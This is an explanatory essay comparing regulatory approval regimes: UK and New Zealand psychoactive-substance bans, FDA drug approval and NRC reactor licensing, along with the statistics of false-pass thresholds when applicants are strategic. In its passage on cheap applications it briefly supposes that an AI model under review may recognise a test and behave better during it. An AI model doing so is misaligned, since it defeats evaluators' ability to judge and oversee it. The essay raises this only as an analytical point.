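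However, the Act left the burden of proof at a criminal trial with the prosecution. A forensic laboratory has to match the seized substance to a reference sample, and the prosecution needs evidence that the substance is psychoactive. If nobody has tested the compound before, someone has to commission tests, and the police then have to decide whether the case is worth pursuing. Scottish prosecutors could not begin prosecutions until May 2017, a year after the ban, because Scottish law requires corroborated evidence and the necessary material was not ready. In England and Wales, 42% of recorded offences went no further because of problems with the evidence or because a prosecution was not in the public interest. An unfamiliar molecule may therefore still have given a dealer some protection, even though it was illegal from the day someone first made it for sale.

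The ban seems to have had no effect on the use of nitrous oxide. In both 2013/14 and 2017/18, about 2.3% of adults had used it in the past year. In November 2023 the government added the gas to the older list, which also made it a crime to possess it in order to get high.

### New Zealand's approval route

New Zealand banned new drugs by default three years before Britain did, and unlike Britain it gave sellers a way to get approval. The New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2013) prohibits a psychoactive product until a regulator within the health ministry is satisfied that it poses "no more than a low risk of harm" to its users. The regulator takes advice from an expert committee and should approve any product that meets this test. As written, the Act creates a full approval regime like the one for medicines. Only one member of parliament voted against it.

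The regulations on what evidence applicants had to supply were not ready, and the ministry feared that banning everything overnight would create a black market. Parliament therefore let products stay on sale temporarily if they had been sold for at least three months without raising safety concerns. Forty-seven products qualified, most of them synthetic cannabis. The regulator rejected others, including six in one batch, according to Scoop's *Authority refuses approval for six psychoactive products* (2013). Corner shops could no longer stock legal highs, so the number of shops selling them fell from 3,000–4,000 to about 150.

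The interim rules still allowed those 47 products by default. Nobody had shown that they were safe, and officials had to find evidence of harm before they could remove one. This was difficult because people who called the poisons centre often said they had taken "synthetic cannabis" without naming the product. The regulator withdrew 12 products after reports of seizures, psychotic episodes and other severe reactions. The ministry expected this phase to last no more than six months, but drafting the regulations took longer, and the regulator, which Brown describes as under-resourced, made few decisions. Meanwhile, the remaining trade was concentrated in a few shops, which attracted protests and heavy press coverage.

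In April 2014, while the opposition was preparing its own bill, the government announced that it would end the interim approvals. The ministry compared four options under severe time pressure. It thought withdrawing only the harmful products would be most proportionate, but too slow. It advised against a permanent ban on all psychoactive products because it would criminalize behaviour that was not necessarily harmful. It recommended revoking the interim approvals and leaving the full approval route open, so that makers could return with evidence.

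### An approval route that nobody can complete

In May 2014, Parliament passed an amendment that revoked the interim approvals and, in practice, closed the approval route. Many people had objected to testing recreational drugs on animals, especially dogs. The amended Act therefore forbids the expert committee to consider any trial that used animals, except foreign trials showing that a product is too dangerous.

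Before Parliament excluded tests on all animals, the ministry had warned about a much milder restriction that allowed tests only on rodents. The Cabinet had agreed to that restriction the previous November, after officials mistakenly said that rabbits were rodents. International guidelines for testing whether a substance harms reproduction call for one rodent species and one other, usually the rabbit. Without tests on rabbits, the ministry wrote, the regulator would probably be unable to establish that a product was low-risk and would have "no option but to reject applications".

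Stewart Jessamine, a senior ministry official, told Brown later that year that no product could be approved without animal testing, because some risks did not yet have a validated alternative test. He thought results from human trials abroad that had followed animal tests might "possibly" be enough, but he expected ethical objections to using those too. The law still allows products to be approved, but it requires proof of low risk and excludes part of the evidence that regulators normally need for such proof.

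Companies would have had a strong reason to apply if they could have won approval. Approval covers a particular product, and competitors cannot rely on the applicant's research, so the first successful company would have had the legal market to itself. James Dunne, a lawyer who had acted for the industry, believed that such a company could have recovered its costs quickly. But he warned that manufacturers would need assurance that a moral panic would not get a low-risk product banned later, so fear of another political reversal may also have discouraged companies.

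By December 2018 nobody had applied for a licence to manufacture, wholesale or retail the products, and the regulator had issued licences only for research and for imports to supply that research. That year's review concluded that the Act could not work as intended unless Parliament removed the bar on animal trials. In its guidance, New Zealand Police (2022) confirmed that there were still no approved products or licensed shops. According to an undated note on the Ministry of Health's register, nobody has ever applied for product approval. The bar was still in the Act in July 2026, and there is no sign that any product has been approved since the police guidance.

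New Zealand therefore has the total ban that its ministry had advised against as disproportionate, although low-risk products should still be approved under the Act. This type of ban is hard to challenge. The ministry had worried that rejected applicants might take the regulator to court, but without applications there are no rejections to contest. The problem would not show up in the usual statistics either, since a regulator that receives no applications has no backlog and no refusals. Whether a regime is a licensing system or a prohibition depends on whether an honest applicant with a good product could obtain the required evidence, and whether the approving body may consider it.

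As in Britain, open sale stopped and the trade went underground. The ministry concluded that the Act had caused this shift and that officials could do little to monitor the underground market. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and seizures of synthetic cannabis rose from 206 in 2015 to 501 in 2017. In late 2018 the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to psychoactive substances. But the ministry had no reliable hospital data, and researchers had noted fewer emergencies involving synthetic cannabis in 2014, so it's unclear how much harm the reversal caused or prevented.

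Neither country has tested the most promising version of the idea, in which buyers can choose a properly tested legal product over a dealer's. The interim period came closest. In roughly its first nine months, licensed shops sold about 3.5 million packets, which suggests that many people will buy from a legal source when there is one. But those products had not passed any safety tests, so the period is weak evidence of how a working approval route would affect the black market.

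### Laughing gas sold for whipping cream

New Zealand has more recently had a problem with the scope of the 2013 Act, which applies only when someone makes, sells or possesses a substance for the "primary purpose" of inducing a psychoactive effect. *What products are considered psychoactive under New Zealand's legal market* (2016) had already found that it was unclear which products the Act covered, and that this affected the penalties. Nitrous oxide has many lawful uses, including whipping cream, so a shop could sell the gas as a "cream charger" and the police would have to prove its real purpose.

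Cream chargers traditionally held about 8.5 grams of nitrous oxide. *Addressing nitrous oxide misuse* (Office of the Minister of Health, 2026) reports that sellers have more recently offered canisters of up to 3.3 litres, which caterers do not buy and for which the ministry could find no legitimate use. One website asked buyers of its supposed kitchen supplies to confirm that they were over 18 and to agree that the health ministry could have their details. Imports of the gas have risen almost six-fold since 2021. Enforcement was possible but laborious, and *'Real harm': Govt announces crackdown on nitrous oxide* (1News, April 2026) reported that five retailers were facing prosecution after police made test purchases.

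The government responded with the Office of the Minister of Health's *Psychoactive Substances (Nitrous Oxide) Regulations 2026* (2026), which treat any nitrous oxide canister holding more than 10 grams as a psychoactive substance, whatever its label says, except for medical and industrial uses. The rule took effect on 5 June, the day after it was published, because the minister wanted to give sellers no time to stockpile or sell off their supplies. Police no longer have to prove intent for these canisters, but sellers can design products to stay under the threshold, and small chargers remain legal to sell for whipping cream.

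For those, New Zealand added a second forbid-by-default regime at the border. According to guidance from the medicines regulator Medsafe (2024), since updated, anyone importing nitrous oxide now needs a permit from the head of the health ministry. Applicants must show that the gas is for a lawful use and that they will take reasonable steps to prevent misuse. An honest importer can supply this evidence, unlike proof of low risk without animal trials. Customs had recorded only 20 importers in the previous year, most of them apparently legitimate, so officials can examine each one.

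Both countries have also kept adding to their older lists. In September 2026 the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Renewal of Temporary Class Drug Order for Etomidate* (2026) extended a temporary ban on the anaesthetic etomidate for another year. The health minister thinks lasting controls on nitrous oxide will probably come under the older law too. Listing a drug gives the police powers that the 2013 Act lacks, such as following a shipment to its buyer and protecting undercover officers who investigate suppliers.

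## How drug approval and nuclear licensing work

New Zealand's approval route failed because applicants could not supply the evidence it required. American drug companies and reactor developers do supply the evidence required of them, at great expense, though the two kinds of evidence have little in common. A drug company gives its product to thousands of people and records what happens to them. A reactor developer cannot expose the public to an accident as a test, so it has to use calculations and component tests to show that a serious accident is very unlikely.

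### How drug law came to require proof

The company that sold the toxic sulfanilamide medicine in 1937 had no legal duty to test it. The FDA could seize the stock only because the company had sold it as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. The 1938 act required evidence that a drug was safe, but not that it worked.

Thalidomide exposed two more weaknesses. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative in the United States in September 1960. The application would have taken effect automatically after 60 days, so the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company withdrew it in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects. By then it had lawfully given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors as part of what it called an investigation. The FDA later counted 17 American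 babies with the defects, some born to women who had taken these samples.

Besides ending automatic approval, the 1962 amendments gave the FDA control over tests on people and required proof that drugs were effective. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had campaigned for years against high drug prices and useless medicines, and the thalidomide scandal got his stalled bill passed.

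Congress also applied the new standard to drugs approved since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had acted on about 3,400 products and found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. This took two decades, but it shows that an agency can review products already on sale, which Posner and Weyl considered too difficult in finance.

### One drug from first trial to withdrawal

Merck developed Vioxx in the 1990s as a painkiller gentler on the stomach than the alternatives. The drug went through every stage of the modern process, including removal from the market.

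Before testing a drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. If the agency doesn't order a hold within 30 days, the trial can start, provided that an ethics board also agrees. Before 1962, sales of a new drug could also go ahead if the agency didn't object. A first trial carries less risk than sales because it involves few people and doctors watch them closely.

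Three phases of trials follow. The table gives typical trial sizes from FDA regulations, and success rates and durations that the trade association BIO and its partners calculated for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | People | Main question | Share that advance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–80 | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Are there signs that it works? | 29% | 3.6 years |
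| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 58% | 3.3 years |
| FDA review | None | Does the evidence support approval? | 91% | 1.3 years |

Multiplying the four shares gives about 8%, so roughly one drug in 12 that enters human trials reaches the market, after ten and a half years on average. Few of the failures are formal refusals by the FDA. Most drugs drop out earlier, after disappointing trial results or because the company loses interest. Cost estimates vary with the data used. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public company accounts to estimate a median of about $1 billion per approved drug, counting failures and the cost of capital. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated an average of $2.6 billion from confidential data that large companies supplied.

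A company whose drug gets through Phase 3 submits a marketing application with the full trial results, the manufacturing process and a proposed label. It also pays a fee of more than $4 million. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the FDA check the analysis, often by rerunning it on individual patients' data, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. The agency sometimes consults a committee of outside experts, whose vote is not binding. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for a priority drug. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and apply again.

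The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the FDA long took this to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own, because chance or bias can distort a single trial. Congress has allowed exceptions since 1997. Roughly half of the drugs approved in 2025 relied on a single Phase 3 study, and in 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one main trial would become the default.

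Drug approval covers a particular product for particular uses, which the label lists along with doses and warnings. The label restricts what the company may claim, but doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month review. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, and reviewers had seen no increase in heart attacks. A larger trial the next year found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning, so it had to negotiate one, and the label did not change until April 2002. In September 2004 a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. Patients on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew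 the drug, which about 80 million people had taken.

Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order label changes and new safety studies, and to restrict how companies distribute a risky drug. Companies must also report serious unexpected reactions within 15 days. If a company will not withdraw a drug voluntarily, the FDA usually has to offer the company a hearing and establish grounds for revoking approval. The default has reversed again by this point, because the company may keep selling the drug until the agency finishes its case. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial found no benefit, but the drug remained on sale until April 2023.

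### Treatments for a handful of patients

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his mutation. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a drug made for one child. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for such treatments, mainly gene editors and drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions.

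The applicant would have to identify the specific biological fault behind the disease, target that fault or something closely connected to it, and have a good record of how the disease develops in untreated patients. It would then have to confirm that the treatment reached its target and show that patients improved. Arnold & Porter emphasize that the framework is a way to meet the existing legal standard and does not replace it.

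Records of untreated patients take the place of a control group. This works best for a disease that always gets worse, because any improvement is then hard to explain except by the treatment. The framework may be of no use for a disease that varies a lot or that few doctors have documented. Companies could cover several versions of a treatment in one application and later add versions for other mutations, so the FDA would partly be approving a method. Because few people will have taken the drug, the agency expects to require more safety data after approval, and more data on effectiveness if the benefit might fade. The draft gives few details of how the agency would enforce this.

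Reviewers under this framework would rely less on counting outcomes and more on understanding how the treatment works, as nuclear regulators have always had to do with reactors.

### The licences a reactor needs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone in the United States to manufacture, acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence. This goes further than the drug rule because it applies even to a company that never sells anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has up to five commissioners and a large technical staff, issues the licences.

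A reactor developer can seek a license under one of several parts of the federal code. Part 50 dates to 1956 and Part 52 to 1989 (NRC, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes Part 50 as a two-step process and Part 52 as a one-step process, both designed largely for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant.

Under Part 50, the developer first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, and later for an operating licence with a final one. It can start building before it has settled every detail of the design, but the NRC may object to something already built. Under Part 52, a combined licence authorizes both construction and operation. Before the operator loads fuel, the NRC must still confirm that the finished plant meets the criteria listed in the licence.

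Part 52 also lets the NRC settle some questions in advance. An early site permit approves a location, and a design certification approves a standard reactor that any later applicant can adopt. A certification resembles a general permit in that the agency does the analysis once, though every plant still needs its own licence. Certification can take years. NuScale applied to certify its small reactor at the end of 2016 and received approval in January 2023.

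### The safety analysis and the hearing

The core of an application is a safety analysis report, in which the developer describes the site and the plant, lists the accidents the plant must withstand, and calculates what would happen in each. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that under the new Part 53, a design-basis accident, meaning one that the safety systems must be able to handle, may not expose a person at the plant's boundary to more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours. That is about 40 times what the average American receives in a year.

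Developers also estimate how likely accidents are. Suppose that a major pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that two cooling systems each fail to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three happen together with an annual probability of

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹,

or once in a billion years. But suppose that one failure in 20 of the first system has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the second. The probability is then about

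10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

which is 50 times higher. Reviewers therefore have to look for shared causes as well as weak components. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators along with the equipment that distributed their power.

Part 53 relies on this type of analysis more than the older rules do. It drops a long list of general design criteria and makes the applicant assess what could go wrong with its own reactor. Under a principle known as defence in depth, the applicant may not rely on any single engineered feature, human action or procedure alone, except in design-basis accidents, which have separate rules.

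Physical evidence must support the calculations. According to the NRC, developers demonstrate safety features through a combination of analyses, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience. A rule issued in October 2026 lets them cite earlier authorizations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but they must explain how any change in design, site or hazards affects the result.

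NRC staff question the applicant, check its analysis and publish a safety evaluation, while others review the environmental effects. The agency can refuse an application because the developer has not provided enough information to judge it. It refused the start-up Oklo's application on these grounds in January 2022, nearly two years after Oklo applied, without finding the reactor unsafe.

The law also requires a hearing before the NRC grants a construction permit, even if nobody objects. Opponents who would be affected can ask for a contested hearing on specific points. Contested hearings often took years, partly because they started only after the staff finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as the agency admits a disputed point, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), an NRC announcement reprinted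 by Newsroom America. The NRC aims to finish most of them within about a year.

These hearings matter more as the public loses other opportunities to comment. The NRC has sped up some licence renewals by replacing full environmental impact statements with shorter assessments, which do not include a public meeting or a comment period on a draft. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that people who want to challenge the environmental review of a renewal can use the contested hearing. Taking part in a hearing is much more demanding than sending in a comment.

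### How long recent reviews took

In 2026 the NRC approved construction permits for three advanced or small reactor projects, all under Part 50. The dates come from NRC (2026) and two reports by the trade news service World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) and *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

| Project | Coolant | Application | Staff safety evaluation | Permit approved | Approximate total |
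|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | Sodium | March 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 | 24 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Water | May 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 16 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Gas | March 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 | 20 months |

The NRC reports shorter times because it starts counting later. It gives 14 months for Clinch River, measured from the start of formal review in July 2025. That project was also the easiest of the three, with a familiar type of coolant and a site the agency had already approved.

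The NRC took almost four years to issue combined licences for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which came into service in 2023 and 2024. Those licences covered both construction and operation. The three new projects' construction permits do not allow them to load fuel until the NRC has reviewed a second application, so comparing the review times exaggerates how much faster the process has become.

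Reviews have still become faster. When the NRC accepted the Kemmerer application, it expected the safety evaluation to take 27 months, but it finished about eight months early. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026) attributes this to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that updated the agency's mission, and says the regulations had barely changed. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but the dates support its point about the regulations. They cannot show whether faster reviews miss more hazards, since none of these reactors is running.

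### The order to rewrite the rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on 23 May 2025. In it, he accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard to the cost of doing so. The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. The new regulations must require a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running.

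If the NRC missed the second deadline, the reactor would remain illegal until the agency decided, just as a drug does when the FDA misses its target. The order would enforce the time limits by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants, so a late decision would cost the agency money.

The NRC did not finish the rewrite on time. A year after the order, POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* counted 27 planned rules, of which the agency had finalized five and proposed seven. Nieh conceded then that some would be late. The target was always ambitious, because the agency normally completes three to six rules a year and spends five to seven years on each. The rules on hearings and demonstration reactors followed in October 2026. The agency proposed the most sweeping changes late in the process. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor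 Licensing Overhaul*, reported on a 553-page proposal in July, and Newsroom America carried the announcement of another broad proposal on licensing and oversight in September.

In May the NRC was still reconsidering how it regulates low doses of radiation. It assumes that any dose adds proportionally to the risk of harm, and it requires plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The order calls this model unscientific and directs the agency to consider fixed limits instead. Changing the model could alter what the NRC accepts as safe enough, while most of the finished rules affect how quickly it makes decisions.

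Outside scrutiny is shrinking too. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress created, has traditionally reviewed licence renewals as well as new reactors. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule narrowing the committee's work to safety-significant issues, especially new ones. The committee's chairman endorsed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the rule, reports that it takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections force the agency to withdraw it, and that it ends mandatory committee review for 85 expected renewals. This would save an estimated 87.5 hours of review per renewal, about two weeks of one person's work. That seems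 a small gain for giving up mandatory independent review, although the estimate excludes the time applicants spend waiting for the committee to meet.

Part 53 has been in force since 29 April 2026. Congress asked for it in 2019, before the order, so that developers of unusual reactors would not need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones. It is optional, and Gayed reports that the NRC had received no applications under it by November. This is not yet evidence of failure, because the projects already under way had applied under Part 50. The Kemmerer project also used one of the main methods behind Part 53. The NRC has proposed a simpler Part 57 for very small reactors, and the order asks it to consider general licences for some of them.

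### Counting patients and calculating accidents

A little arithmetic explains why the two regimes use such different evidence. If an injury strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers liver failure, reviewers can be 95% confident that the drug causes it in fewer than one patient in 1,000. A million users could still include nearly 1,000 cases, so monitoring has to continue after approval. The increase in heart attacks from Vioxx was harder to detect because heart attacks are common anyway. Researchers could see it only by comparing large groups.

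The NRC's benchmark for reactors is severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the same formula, showing this from experience would take 30,000 reactor-years without such damage. The whole American fleet of about 95 reactors would need more than 300 years to accumulate that much experience, and a new design starts with no operating history.

A drug trial can reveal an injury that nobody predicted, if the injury is common enough and appears soon enough. Engineering analysis can cover an accident that has never happened, but only if someone has thought of it. A reactor review therefore has the same weakness as a list of prohibitions, because it may omit the accident that matters. Defence in depth partly addresses this, since a strong containment building can hold back radiation whatever caused the leak.

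Drug reviewers can also more easily weigh benefits against harms, because both mostly fall on the same patients, who have agreed to take the drug. The people near a reactor bear its risk whether or not they use its electricity. The NRC has traditionally asked whether the public is adequately protected, without weighing the risk against the value of the power. The 2025 order directs it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well.

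### Leverage after approval

Two-step reactor licensing gives the NRC a second chance to refuse when the developer has the most to lose, having spent billions on a plant that cannot earn anything without an operating licence. The FDA has no equivalent second decision after it approves a drug, so it relies on follow-up studies, warnings and the threat of withdrawal.

The NRC also keeps inspectors permanently at operating plants, and it can order a shutdown. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for two years. A reactor licence lasts at most 40 years before the operator has to apply for renewal, whereas a drug approval does not expire.

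Approval does protect reactor owners from some later safety requirements. To impose a new one on a licensed plant, the NRC must generally show that the improvement is substantial and worth the cost, unless the plant would otherwise fall short of adequate protection. The order also asks for stringent limits on design changes during construction. Developers need some assurance of this kind before they invest, but stronger assurance makes safety depend more on what reviewers noticed before construction began.

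## How strict the test must be when applicants are strategic

Drug and reactor reviewers both decide how much doubt about a product they will accept. This choice is easiest to study in drug trials, because reviewers can use the probability that a worthless drug would do at least as well as the tested one by luck. The drug passes if that probability is below a threshold, usually 2.5%. The threshold is therefore the false-pass rate, the probability that a worthless product passes. If it is lowered, fewer worthless drugs pass, but a trial of the same size will also fail more useful ones.

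### Balancing the two errors

The 2.5% convention is the same for a mild illness as for a fatal one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out which threshold would do patients the least harm. If *a* is the false-pass rate and *b* is the probability that the trial fails a useful drug, the expected harm per patient after the trial is

½*ac*₁ + ½*bc*₂,

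where *c*₁ is the harm that a useless drug does through side effects and *c*₂ is the harm of going without a useful one. The halves come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not, and this starting probability is what makes the analysis Bayesian. The full model adds the harm during the trial, when volunteers may take a useless drug and everyone else has to wait for a useful one. It then finds the threshold and trial size that minimize the total.

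Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both costs from American data on death and disability in 2010, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug and *c*₂ at the severity of the disease. These are six of the 25 diseases they analysed.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-pass rate | Useful drugs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
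| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

In the model, rejecting a useful drug for pancreatic cancer does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so it is worth approving more than a quarter of the useless ones. Prostate cancer is less severe on average and far more common, which justifies a larger trial and a stricter threshold. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), puts the share of useless drugs worth approving at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

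The figures for the deadliest diseases are probably too high. The model treats the harm from rejecting a useful drug as equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if every useful drug were a cure. If a useful drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ would be about 0.07. The best threshold would then be close to 4.5%, which is the model's result for a type of pneumonia with that severity and similarly few patients.

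The assumption that half of the drugs work is more troublesome, because companies choose which drugs to test knowing how strict the test will be. The assumption fits the current record fairly well, since 58% of the drugs that enter Phase 3 go on to an application, but companies chose those drugs under the current test. If the FDA announced a threshold of 27.9%, a worthless drug that would earn $1 billion if approved would be worth an expected $279 million to a company that put it through a trial. Companies would then test drugs that they now don't, and far fewer than half of the drugs tested might work.

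### When a worthless product is worth testing

Suppose a company knows that its product is worthless. The product passes with probability *a*, approval is worth *R*, and applying costs *C*, including the tests. On average, applying pays whenever

*aR* > *C*,

so the approving body can deter the company only by keeping

*a* < *C*/*R*.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) proposed this ratio as the threshold for approval. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) estimated it at around 15% for an average Phase 3 trial, so approval is worth just under seven times what the trial costs. By that estimate, the usual 2.5% threshold is stricter than deterrence requires.

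Bluffing is most profitable, however, when trials are unusually cheap and the drug is unusually profitable, a case that Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) considered in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. If a drug would earn $10 billion and its trials cost $50 million in total, the figure they use, *C*/*R* is 0.5%. With one trial that a worthless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the expected return on a worthless drug is $250 million, so applying is profitable. If the drug has to pass two independent trials, the false-pass rate falls to 0.025², or 0.0625%, and the expected return falls to $6.25 million, so applying loses money.

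The table shows how valuable approval must be for an applicant to break even on a worthless drug. The $1 million cost column is relevant to applications that consist mostly of documents.

| What the drug must pass | False-pass rate | Break-even value if applying costs $50 million | Break-even value if applying costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials at 2.5% | 0.0625% | $80 billion | $1.6 billion |
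| One trial at 0.5% | 0.5% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| One trial at 2.5% | 2.5% | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Either of two trials at 2.5% | 4.94% | $1 billion | $20 million |

Few drugs earn $80 billion, so requiring two trials deters nearly all applicants from seeking approval for drugs they know don't work. Bates and colleagues consider it unusual for the FDA to accept a drug that passes only one of two trials, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one success in two trials.

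Bates and colleagues acknowledge that other things deter bluffing too. Insurers may not pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company can lose its reputation. Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug is worthless. But they have a huge supply of abandoned candidates, some of which have a small chance of working.

The formula does not cover such long shots, but it can easily be extended. Suppose a candidate has a 1% chance of working, and a drug that works passes a trial 80% of the time. If approval is worth $10 billion, the expected payoff is $70 million even under the two-trial rule. Testing costs $50 million, so the company goes ahead. The strictness of the rule then determines what share of approved drugs work. If companies tested many candidates like this, about 9% of the approved drugs would be worthless under the two-trial rule, compared with about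 76% if one trial at 2.5% were enough.

### When applying becomes cheap

If applying cost $1 million instead of $50 million, the tolerable false-pass rate for the $10 billion product would fall from 0.5% to 0.01%, and two trials at 2.5% each would no longer deter a bluff.

AI cannot cut a drug company's costs this far by writing its application, because most of the money goes on treating patients and recording what happens to them. But many other applications consist mainly of documents, such as risk assessments, safety plans and arguments that a product meets a standard. If AI can write these convincingly, *C* may fall to little more than the filing fee, and *a* may rise because a weak case will read as well as a strong one. An AI model under review may also recognize a test and behave better during it, which would raise *a* too. An approving body that kept the same standard would therefore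 deter fewer bad applicants than before, even if the number of applications did not grow. This is an inference from the formula, which Tetenov and Bates and colleagues applied only to drug trials.

Cheap applications also make it practical to keep trying. If a worthless product has a 2.5% chance of approval each time, independently of earlier attempts, it needs 40 attempts on average. These would cost $2 billion at $50 million each, but $40 million at $1 million each. Approving bodies can make repeated attempts harder by requiring applicants to disclose earlier ones.

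A similar problem occurs when an applicant tests many claims about one product. If 20 false claims each have a 2.5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that how much stricter each test should be depends on the cost of testing extra claims. If extra claims cost nothing to test, each claim needs a much stricter test. If costs rise in proportion to the number of claims, no correction is needed.

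The approving body could also make applying expensive again. At a false-pass rate of 2.5%, a fee of about $250 million would be needed to deter the $10 billion bluff. A fee that large would shut out honest applicants with small products, so the fee would have to depend on what approval is worth. A deposit refunded on approval would be easier on honest applicants, who usually pass. The approving body could instead require evidence that nobody can produce by writing, such as measurements by an independent laboratory.

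### Choosing when to stop and what to submit

The formula applies to a single test, but applicants often decide when they have tested enough. Suppose a company checks its results at five points during a trial and stops the first time they pass at the 2.5% level. A worthless drug's chance of passing then rises to about 7%.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows which reward schemes deter bluffing no matter when the applicant stops. The schemes base rewards on a running score of the evidence, whose expected value for a worthless product is never more than 1, whatever stopping rule the applicant uses. A worthless product therefore has at most a 1 in 80 chance of ever reaching a score of 80, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. If entry costs $50 million, the approving body could let the applicant earn $2 billion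 when the score reaches 80 and another $5 billion when it reaches 200. On average, a worthless product would earn at most $25 million from each step, or $50 million in total, which is no more than the cost of entry. The FDA could not copy this exactly because it does not limit what companies earn from a drug, but first approving the drug for a small group of patients would have a similar effect.

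*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that can submit its product, test it again or withdraw it after each public test result. The company starts out knowing more about the product's quality than the regulator, but neither is certain of it. Companies with good early results tend to submit quickly, so a long series of tests can be a bad sign. The regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. As a result, the products it approves are often no better on average than the minimum it would accept.

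Expensive tests do not always prevent false approvals in this model, because a regulator who sees a company keep paying for them may infer that the product is good and approve it too readily. After long testing, false approvals are therefore more likely for small firms, which find tests more expensive, while after short testing they are more likely for large firms. Carpenter and Ting examined 25 years of FDA drug approvals and found support for the less intuitive prediction that errors can become rarer as firms get bigger. The data are observational, so other differences between large and small firms could explain the pattern.

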